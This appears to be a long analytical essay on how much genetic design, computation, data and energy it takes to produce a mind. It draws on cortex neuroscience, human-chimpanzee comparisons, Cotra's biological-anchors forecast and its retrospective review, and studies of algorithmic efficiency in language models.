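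The best-known evidence for a uniform cortex comes from ferrets. In 2000 a team led by Jitendra Sharma reported redirecting nerves from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. This region developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use it to see. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes mainly in what is visual cortex in sighted people. In both cases the input seems to determine much of what a region does.

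The ferrets' rewired cortex didn't work as well as normal visual cortex. Cannell suggests that the surgery may have been too crude, but the auditory cortex might also be partly specialised for sound. Both cases involve one sense replacing another, so they are weaker evidence about planning or language. Cannell adds that many different learning algorithms produce cortex-like features when trained on natural images or sounds. He takes this to support a single method, but it also means that a program can have such features without using the brain's method.

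*Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* emphasises that each brain region reliably does the same job in different people. When surgeons stimulate a given spot, different patients report a feeling in the same part of the body. People with damage to Broca's area struggle to produce words but understand speech, while people with damage to Wernicke's area speak fluent nonsense. The essay infers that each region probably has its own complicated wiring. Consistent location alone doesn't show this, because the nerves from the eyes reach the same part of the cortex in nearly everyone, so even a perfectly uniform cortex would put vision in the same place each time.

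Abilities that appear before an animal could have learned them are better evidence. Zador describes monkeys that grew up without seeing a face and still preferred faces when they first saw them. Young rats form a mental map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In many cases, animals seem to inherit a general structure and learn the details from experience. A person may inherit circuits suited to recognising faces, but still has to learn to recognise particular people.

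Some of this specialisation could be outside the cortex. Spiders have no cortex, yet they hunt from birth. Mammals locate sounds with a circuit in which nerve fibres of different lengths delay the signals from each ear, so that different cells respond to sounds from different directions. A uniform cortex could work alongside many such inborn circuits. The design of the cortex would then stay small, but the circuits would add to the design of the whole brain.

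Even Cannell doesn't think the cortex works alone. He compares the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, to a computer's central processor because he thinks they learn to direct information between regions of the cortex. In his account, the thalamus relays signals, the hippocampus stores and replays memories, and the amygdala and related regions help determine what the animal finds rewarding. A programmer who tried to build a mind from the cortical circuit alone might end up with a powerful learner that had no sensible way of choosing what to learn or do.

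The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Zador stresses inborn abilities, but he also notes that visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring, and he thinks one basic circuit with minor variations may support many tasks. The two sides still disagree about how much information the variations need. A single learning method accounts for most of the cortex if the variations amount to a few settings for each region. But if each region needs thousands of precise adjustments, which could still fit in the genome, someone who copied only the basic circuit would be missing most of the design. Nobody has measured how the genome's information divides between the basic circuit and its variations.

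### What changed between chimpanzees and people

The last argument uses the difference between human and chimpanzee brains, so it doesn't require anyone to understand the whole of either. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* dates the split between the two lineages to about 7 million years ago. That allows around 300,000 generations, which under the hard-steps model probably leaves time for at most one very unlikely change.

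The claim that human and chimpanzee genomes are about 99 percent identical comes from the first chimpanzee genome, published in 2005, which differed from the human genome at 1.23 percent of the letters that researchers could match. *MUMmer4* compared newer versions in 2018 and put the difference at 1.93 percent. It matched 2.78 billion letters, which left about a tenth of the human sequence without a clear partner, partly because the chimpanzee genome was still unfinished. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) filled in the highly repetitive regions where the older sequences were weakest, including some families of genes that only one lineage has. Any percentage therefore depends on whether it includes stretches that one species has and the other lacks.

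A 1.93 percent difference is still about 54 million letters. If half of them changed on the human side, our lineage accumulated 27 million changes. At about 10 bits each to record the place and the new letter, a compressed list would take more than 30 megabytes, which is larger than Kurzweil's figure for the whole design. Most of these changes probably have no effect, but we can't tell from the percentage which ones matter. The short time since the split is better evidence that evolution didn't redesign the brain.

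Counts of brain cells also suggest that people have more neurons than other primates because they have a bigger brain of the same type. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a method of dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. Her team found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. The total is roughly what would be expected of a primate brain that size. In primates, brain weight rises roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. In rodents, neurons tend to get bigger as brains do, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs far more than ten times as much.

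Evolution may have done more than scale up the brain, since counting neurons doesn't show how they connect. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that our brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's but thinks better algorithms account for most of the difference in ability. He argues that if size were enough, evolution would have produced people much sooner, because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly. This argument works only if a bigger brain would have been worth the extra food and more dangerous births, which may not have been true for most of the time before humans appeared.

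### Three readings of the gap

Yudkowsky interprets human history as evidence that a small change can have very large effects. In the 2011 debate he called our intelligence the last layer of icing on the cake, because chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as we do but play no part in the economy. He expected one AI project to cross a similar threshold and leave the rest behind. If he is right, an AI that seems only slightly short of human ability might need just one modest improvement to become far more capable, and its earlier usefulness would give little warning of the jump.

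Christiano accepts that the change was fast but attributes this to evolution not having selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Simple changes may greatly improve a trait that nothing has been optimising. AI developers do select for useful work, so they should find the easy improvements early and make steadier progress.

This is a good reply for any ability that developers measure and sell. It is less reassuring about abilities they neglect, where it implies that sudden gains will occur. How much natural selection neglected intelligence is also debatable. Chimpanzees make tools and keep track of complicated social relationships, so selection must have favored learning and planning to some degree. If people use those same abilities to do science, a large jump is harder to explain by neglect.

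The third reading, Hanson's, gives most of the credit to culture. If the decisive change let people accumulate knowledge, it needn't have made any one person much cleverer. Some who hold this view add that a species can gain this ability only once. A language model already learns from much of what people have written, so making it slightly more intelligent wouldn't produce a similar gain.

Apes raised by people provide a partial test. Kanzi, a bonobo whom Yudkowsky discusses as a famously clever chimpanzee, picked up human skills as an infant by watching researchers teach his mother, yet he didn't come close to doing science. Access to culture evidently isn't enough without a brain that can absorb it. But his brain might have lacked a specific talent for learning from others, rather than general intelligence, and that would easily fit the culture reading.

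Yudkowsky grants that humans may have crossed a threshold that let knowledge accumulate, but he doubts that they are far past it. People can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another, whereas AI systems could duplicate an expert thousands of times and share everything the copies learned. He asks why the printing press did so much if speech and writing had already provided most of the benefit. His imagined opponent replies that going from no accumulation to a little may matter far more than going from a little to almost perfect. On the culture reading, AI could still make large gains, but as much from sharing and copying as from a better design for each mind.

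These readings disagree about why the change to the brain had such large effects, and therefore about how abruptly AI might improve, but they largely agree that the change was small. Zador makes the same point over a longer period. He knows of no fundamentally new principle in the human brain that a mouse's brain lacks, and in 2019 he thought the gap between a mouse and a person might be smaller than the gap between AI and a mouse.

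The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that the final addition to the brain's design was small, but it doesn't measure the design that evolution started with. Our ancestors 7 million years ago already had a primate brain with hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind it, and a small change to it could have large effects, just as an update of a few kilobytes can transform a program that took years to write. The best estimate for the whole design is still the genome's few tens of megabytes, plus an unknown contribution from the cell. That is far too little to store an adult's knowledge, but it leaves plenty of room for a mind with thousands of inborn parts.

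## How much computation and data it takes to produce a mind

Because the human genome holds only a few tens of megabytes of information, people have to learn almost everything they know. Learning takes computation, data and energy, and the human brain is the only example of how much of each is enough for general intelligence. Researchers have used it to estimate how much computation it would take to train an artificial mind. Their estimates range from about 10^24 FLOP, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-4, to 10^41 FLOP, far more than any foreseeable computer could perform.

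### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does. The method he takes most seriously counts the signals that pass between neurons. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gives a short version. A brain has about 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each carries roughly one spike a second, and imitating the effect of a spike probably takes about one FLOP:

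10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10^15 FLOP/s

Any of these numbers could be off by a factor of ten. For example, Zador assumes at least 1,000 connections per neuron, which gives a minimum of only 10^14 synapses. But a neuron's branches may do some computing of their own, which would increase the computation needed to imitate each spike. Carlsmith finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and thinks the reasons to go lower are stronger than the reasons to go higher.

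Another method takes the computation needed to imitate a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec used the retina and estimated 10^13 operations a second. Carlsmith gives this approach less weight, because the retina may not be typical and nobody knows everything the visual cortex does.

Physics offers a ceiling. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, and the brain runs on about 20 watts:

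20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second

If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOPs a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. He is a philosopher rather than a neuroscientist, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates.

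These are estimates of what would be enough with the right software, and a design better than the brain's might need less. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound and adjusts Carlsmith's estimate modestly downward.

One of Nvidia's H100 chips nominally performs 10^15 FLOP/s, so by this measure a single chip could match a brain. Memory may be a bigger obstacle. Storing one byte for each of 10^15 synapses takes a million gigabytes, and an H100 has 80, so the synapses alone would fill more than 12,000 chips. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he couldn't store all the connection strengths, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. A design that doesn't copy the brain synapse by synapse might avoid this problem, but Carlsmith's estimates assume that there is enough memory.

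### A lifetime of learning

Training usually takes far more computation than a single use of the finished system. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but its designers used about 10^19 to train it. The closest human equivalent is everything a brain computes while it grows up. A billion seconds is about 32 years, which gives:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

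OpenAI used about a third of the human figure to train GPT-3 in 2020. Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train PaLM, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the human figure, and xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times.

GPT-4 could state more facts than anyone alive, but it couldn't have done most people's jobs without help. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, people therefore learn to be generally capable with much less computation than OpenAI's methods needed in 2022. This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate for the brain, because Carlsmith's range implies a lifetime total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. At the top of that range, GPT-4's training used only a fifth as much computation as a person does.

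### What it would cost to rerun evolution

The lifetime total counts computation only from birth, when the brain already has the structure that evolution gave it. Anyone who thinks most of the training happened during evolution has to count that computation too.

Shulman and Bostrom start with 10^19 insects and assign each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly. They multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time, and assume that evolution needed a billion years. The simplest common models take about 1,000 FLOP/s to simulate one neuron. Models that lump neurons together could take as little as 1 FLOP/s per neuron, and very detailed ones about 10^10. Simulating the billion years in one year would then take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

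The low end of that range looks like a slip. Their own inputs give a number a thousand times higher:

10^25 neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 10^9 years in one year = 10^34 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^41 FLOP in total

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, estimated about 10^41 FLOP in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Alexander explains that she multiplied 10^20 animals by 10^5 FLOP/s each and by 10^16 seconds, and treated every animal as a nematode worm because nematodes vastly outnumber the rest. The two calculations use different animals and different amounts of computation per neuron, so the close match is partly luck. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft by other forecasters, checks the figure against thermodynamics and gets an upper bound of 2 × 10^40, which is five times lower, a small difference for a number this large.

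When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer performed 10^16 FLOP/s. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would make them 10^15 times as powerful, only just enough to reach 10^31 FLOP/s.

Engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution's waste. Shulman and Bostrom say no one knows how much computation this would save, and that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The largest saving would reduce 10^41 FLOP to 10^16, which a gaming graphics card performs in under two minutes. A saving that large is hard to believe, since researchers have run much bigger searches without finding a mind, but the calculation shows how little the upper bound constrains a forecast.

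The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the simulated animals to live in. If that world had to be accurate down to the atoms, nobody could ever run the simulation. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. That seems reasonable but remains untested for anything like general intelligence.

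### Turning biology into dates

Cotra used these figures to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when a developer would be able to afford it. For the amount of computation, she used six "biological anchors", which Epoch AI summarises as follows:

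| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes by age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 65% across the three neural-network anchors |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | (included above) |
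| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | (included above) |
| Genome | A system with one adjustable number for each byte of the genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all six are too low.

The lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher than the simple sum. Cotra raised it partly because the devices people build tend to be less efficient than nature's. The simple sum also implied that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had a substantial chance of being transformative, and it plainly wasn't.

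The neural-network anchors get most of the weight in Cotra's forecast. In Alexander's account, she assumed that a human-level network would run at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the brain's rate, and would have about 10^15 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. She then estimated how much data it would need from measured relationships between network size and data. The computation needed for each example depends on the "horizon", or how long it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. The horizon is about a second for playing a slot machine and may be ten years for starting a company. A system that can learn to run companies by practising shorter tasks has a much shorter horizon than one that has to run thousands of companies to the end. Cotra considered the length of the horizon the largest uncertainty in the forecast.

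To convert the amount of computation needed into a date, she projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 percent of the largest economy's output.

In a simplified version of Cotra's model, a training run requires 10^33 FLOP. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the run would have cost $10^16, more money than exists. If better algorithms and falling computing prices each halve the cost every two and a half years, the cost falls by about 43 percent a year. If spending rises by about 41 percent a year, spending matches the cost in about 2040, at roughly $170 billion. Cotra's full model assigned probability to all six anchors and gave a 10 percent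 chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

### An operation in a brain and an operation in a chip

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, thinks this kind of forecast can't work. He imagines an argument with Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the brain by about 2010 and that strong AI would arrive with them. The computers came roughly on time, but strong AI didn't. Moravec had a graph only for available computing power, but Yudkowsky says the arrival of strong AI also depends on how much researchers know about intelligence and how much computing power it takes to build a mind with that knowledge.

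Yudkowsky also argues that the number of operations a brain performs is a poor guide to how many a computer needs. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a task that takes a person about half a second has to be done in about 100 consecutive steps. The brain makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can take a billion consecutive steps each second, and a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, while a slow parallel machine can't imitate a fast serial one. He compares the brain to a word processor limited to 100 steps a second, which might need a billion processors. That wouldn't mean word processing inherently takes that much computation. Synapses are also noisy, so it takes many of them to do a sum that a few transistors do exactly. He is therefore confident that someone who understood intelligence well enough could build a mind that needs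 fewer operations than a brain.

He is probably right, and Carlsmith doesn't claim otherwise. But the advantage helps only designs that use long chains of steps. Today's neural networks get most of their speed from chips that do thousands of operations at once, much as brains do. We also can't tell from the argument how long it will take to acquire the understanding. The argument therefore supports the view that a mind will eventually take little computation to run, but it doesn't show that the method is easy to discover.

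It more seriously weakens the case for using brains as a target. Alexander imagines a Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts that ships will do the same once they are as big as the Moon. Cotra's best defence is that she didn't treat her anchors as the only route. She considered training one giant model an unusually brute-force approach, so her estimate is something like a loose upper limit on how long AI will take.

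### How the forecast turned out

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, revisits Cotra's forecast six years later. He credits her with expecting AI to improve mainly because developers used more computation, and with predicting the growth in spending and the fall in prices fairly well. But he thinks her median date is about twenty years too late.

Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year. Alexander relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Epoch estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved by about 200 percent a year, or threefold. Computation and algorithms together improved 10.7-fold a year rather than the expected 3.6-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) argues that algorithmic efficiency improves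 16- to 60-fold a year when later developers are catching up with an existing level of ability.

Cotra took her number mainly from a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected general intelligence to be harder to improve than a simple benchmark. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks, where researchers haven't yet used up the easy gains. She had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

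In the simplified calculation above, replacing Cotra's rate with a threefold yearly gain moves the date from 2040 to 2030. Crox also got 2030 when he put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version of the model. Alexander had tested Cotra's model in 2022 by changing several assumptions at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The model seemed robust because some of his changes made AI arrive sooner and others later.

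Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's objection was partly right. Yudkowsky expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and none had by early 2026. But he also said Cotra's dates were too late, and Alexander agrees with him about that.

These judgments may be premature. A corrected model that gives 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but it will be confirmed only if transformative AI arrives around then. Alexander also rules out Cotra's shortest horizon using measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete. But Cotra's horizon is roughly how long feedback takes to arrive during training, and a system might learn to do week-long tasks from feedback that arrives in minutes.

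David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the review, found another weakness, which Alexander reports in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra assumed that AI algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based on comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contain almost no information about AI in 2020. The forecast's success in predicting trends in spending and prices therefore doesn't show that its biological estimates were right.

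### Words and watts

A child who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 100 million words by age 18. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. At three-quarters of a word per token, this is about 11 trillion words, or more than 100,000 times what the child has heard.

Children also learn from their other senses. If each optic nerve carries about a megabyte a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly twice the size of Llama's training text. But children born blind receive almost none of this and still learn to speak, reason and work, so extra sensory data can't explain most of the gap.

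The comparison is unfair to the model in other ways. Llama learned several languages, a great deal of programming, and facts about medicine, law and thousands of other subjects, which is far more than any child learns. Meta also had little reason to economise on text, because it already had plenty and computation was expensive. A brain has far fewer words to learn from but much more computation for each one. By age 18 it has performed about 6 × 10^15 FLOP for every word it has heard, nearly 2,000 times as many as Meta's computers performed for each word of training text. Most of that computation goes to seeing, moving and other tasks, but the rest could still let people learn much more from each sentence.

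Brains also use far less energy. A 20-watt brain consumes about 3,200 kilowatt-hours in 18 years. Meta reported using 30.8 million hours of H100 time to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. At 700 watts per chip, that is about 22 million kilowatt-hours before cooling, almost 7,000 times what the brain consumes.

The brain's computing speed determines how much of that gap is due to the way machines learn. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, Meta's computers performed about 70 times as many operations as a brain does in 18 years, and each operation took about 100 times as much energy as one in the brain. Better chips could then close more of the gap than better learning could. If the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, Meta's computers performed almost 7,000 times as many operations, but each took about the same energy as one in the brain. Nearly all of the gap would then come from how brains and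 machines use their operations.

Energy use is a weak reason to expect minds to remain expensive. Training Llama took less energy than the brains of 7,000 people use while growing up, and a developer can copy a trained model, while every person has to grow up separately. Even a machine that needed 10,000 times a brain's power would cost only about $20 an hour to run, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

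### Did evolution do the learning already?

Byrnes takes the efficiency of human learning as evidence that the cortex uses a much better method than anything in AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates the training computation at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which a brain running at 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s would perform in a billion seconds. The estimate therefore holds only if the brain's speed is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range and the first artificial version of the cortex's method is about as efficient as the original.

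The usual reply is that children learn quickly because evolution has done most of the learning for them. On this view, a language model has to make up for hundreds of millions of years of evolution as well as a childhood, so it isn't surprising that training one takes 15 trillion tokens.

The size of the genome limits this reply. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. The useful part of the genome is about 75 megabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of that. Evolution can't have passed on anything like the knowledge that a language model gets from text, and nobody inherits a vocabulary. But it could have passed on a good way of learning, inborn circuits, and a sense of what is worth paying attention to.

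If so, the two explanations are closer than they seem, because evolution mostly produced a method of learning. An engineer who discovered the same method by reasoning or by studying brains would not have to repeat the search. Byrnes can accept that evolution needed an enormous search to produce the cortex and still expect copying it to take little computation.

His argument works only if the valuable part is a few general ideas. If it is instead thousands of precise settings, each of which can be judged only after a mind has developed with it, researchers would have to raise and compare an enormous number of artificial minds. Cotra's genome anchor describes roughly this situation. Its estimate of 10^33 FLOP equals the computation a billion human brains would perform by age 32, and is about two million times the computation used for Grok 4.

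We can't tell from children's efficiency which of these is right, because a child would need equally few words in both cases. A better test would be to build a learner from a few general principles, without a huge search over its settings, and see whether it could master language and reasoning from 100 million words. Until someone runs that test, the gap between people and language models is good evidence that a more efficient way to learn exists, but we can't infer much from it about how hard that way is to find.

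Even if Byrnes has also greatly underestimated the computation needed for training, the outlook wouldn't change very much. Cotra's lifetime anchor of 10^28 FLOP is half a million times Byrnes's estimate, but only 20 times the computation used for Grok 4. At the fourfold to sixfold yearly growth that Sarma and colleagues report, the largest training runs would reach 10^28 FLOP in about two years. A hobbyist with a gaming card couldn't train a brain-like system that needed this much computation, but a few of the richest companies could do so soon after they learned how.

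## Whether AI has advanced by a few ideas, many small ones or more computing power

We can test the competing views of how hard minds are to build against the history of language models. If Yudkowsky is right, a few ideas should account for most of the improvement. Hanson would expect it to come from many small ideas and a growing stock of knowledge, while Moravec and Sutton would expect it to come from faster computers. These explanations are hard to separate because some of the best ideas help little without a lot of computing power.

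### How to measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 2 × 10^21 FLOP, the new method is five times as efficient. A developer who switches to the new method and uses the same amount of computation as before reaches the performance the old method would have reached with five times as much.

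This comparison is reliable only if nothing else changes, but the training data nearly always does, so better data can be mistaken for a better method. Researchers can score two models on how well they predict the same text, but a model trained on textbooks will predict a textbook better than one trained on forum posts, even if both use the same method. Scoring them on exam questions avoids this problem, but a developer can raise the score by training on material that resembles the exam.

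Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, makes the measurement even harder. Developers rarely publish how much computation they spend on it, and a 2026 review by Epoch AI found no estimate that fully captures its effects, which could be large. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did about as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with ten times as much computation, although they cost more to run.

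### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues studied hundreds of language models and estimated that training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, not counting gains from better chips. Their main estimate of the rate is that the computation needed halved every eight months, which means efficiency rose nearly threefold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the ideas responsible for these gains.

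The obvious candidate for a major idea is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Many earlier language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can draw directly on every earlier word when it processes each word, and chips can work on a whole passage at once.

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablation experiments on small models, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more computation the model then needed. Most changes, such as new ways of encoding word order, improved efficiency less than twofold. All the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, produced a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so some of them evidently overlap. Other research suggests further gains from better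 data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word. Those bring the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 to explain.

Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and measured how far each model's prediction error stayed above the minimum that the randomness of text allows. This excess error fell with training computation, C, as a power law:

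excess error = A × C^−α, with α = 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs

An LSTM needs computation proportional to C^1.39 to match a transformer trained with computation C, because 0.093 / 0.067 ≈ 1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's computation to the transformer's therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at an easy level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a harder one.

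The other improvement that mattered more at larger scales concerned how to divide a budget. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger model, with relatively little extra text. In 2022 a DeepMind team, whose model was called Chinchilla, found that developers should increase the size of the model and the amount of text equally. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the budget of a notable model in 2023:

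352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

That is within a factor of about 6.5 of Ho's estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain, and the transformer and Chinchilla together account for 88 percent.

The total is extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale in question. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25 percent in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. The total was 6,930 in an earlier version of the paper. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

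If the result holds up, Yudkowsky was right that one design idea could do more than all the later refinements put together. But the result doesn't fit his picture of a small team with a modest computer. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods gave only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have provided. A small team might not have recognised how good the transformer was, because much of its advantage appears only in large training runs. Computing power can therefore help researchers discover better methods as well as train models, which supports Moravec's account of why early AI researchers struggled.

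Hanson's thousands of small insights contribute little in these experiments, but the experiments measure gains in FLOP, which leaves out many such insights. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up training without changing the number of operations, and other changes mainly stop large training runs from failing.

The results also make any trend in algorithmic efficiency harder to interpret. If developers stopped inventing new methods and only trained ever larger transformers, all with the same mixture-of-experts design, their models would stay exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer but gain about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. A graph that used the LSTM as its baseline could therefore show exponential progress in methods even though the methods had not changed.

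### Better data

Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released nearly six years later. The two have broadly similar designs, yet if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, as some recent estimates suggest, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the difference comes from data. Developers used to train on whatever they could scrape from the web, but now they filter it heavily, generate synthetic text with other models, and pay experts to write examples of the tasks they want a model to do. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025.

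Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effect of better training text from that of better recipes for building a model. They trained small models on combinations of seven published recipes and seven collections of text, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times as much computation, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one helped as much as using 3.7 times as much.

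These gains overlap. Multiplied together they would come to 44-fold, but replacing both the text and the recipe gained only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The largest runs used less than a millionth of GPT-4's training computation, and Patel and Han warn that the balance could change at larger scales. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. Better recipes may matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from breaking down, which wouldn't show up in a small experiment. Most of the newer text collections are more careful selections from the same scrape of the web, so this source of improvement will eventually run out.

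The importance of data supports Hanson's view that ability comes mostly from knowing a lot. Much of the work on data also consists of small decisions about which data to keep. But the system learns its knowledge instead of having programmers write it in, so its design can stay small.

### Yearly rates and the cost of catching up

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also led by Ho, combines many tests into a single scale of ability and estimates how quickly the computation needed to train a model to a given level has fallen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, focuses more on the resources needed to run a model. He pools one estimate for running models, based on a test of graduate-level science, with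 three for training them.

MIRI gets its much higher rate for catching up by taking a level of ability that a model has already reached, finding the later models that each reached it with less training computation than any before them, and fitting a line through those models. The slope differs between levels of ability. The median is a 16-fold reduction in computation a year, and an average using weights the analyst chose is about 60-fold.

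| Source | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3× | Computation in the main training run needed for a fixed level of text prediction, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6× (2× to 50× across model families) | Training computation needed for a fixed level of ability across many tests |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Training computation the most efficient models need to match an existing ability, 2023–2025 |
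| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Advantage over an LSTM, extrapolated to the budgets of notable models, 2012–2023 |
| Patel and Han | 1.6× | Better public recipes and text in small experiments, 2019–2025 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) | Pooled estimate, chiefly of the computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | One researcher's best guess for all training, including post-training |

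Even estimates of the same thing are uncertain. Extrapolating from a few AI models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year. Ho's 2024 estimate avoids such extremes by fitting one statistical model to all the data, but it assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

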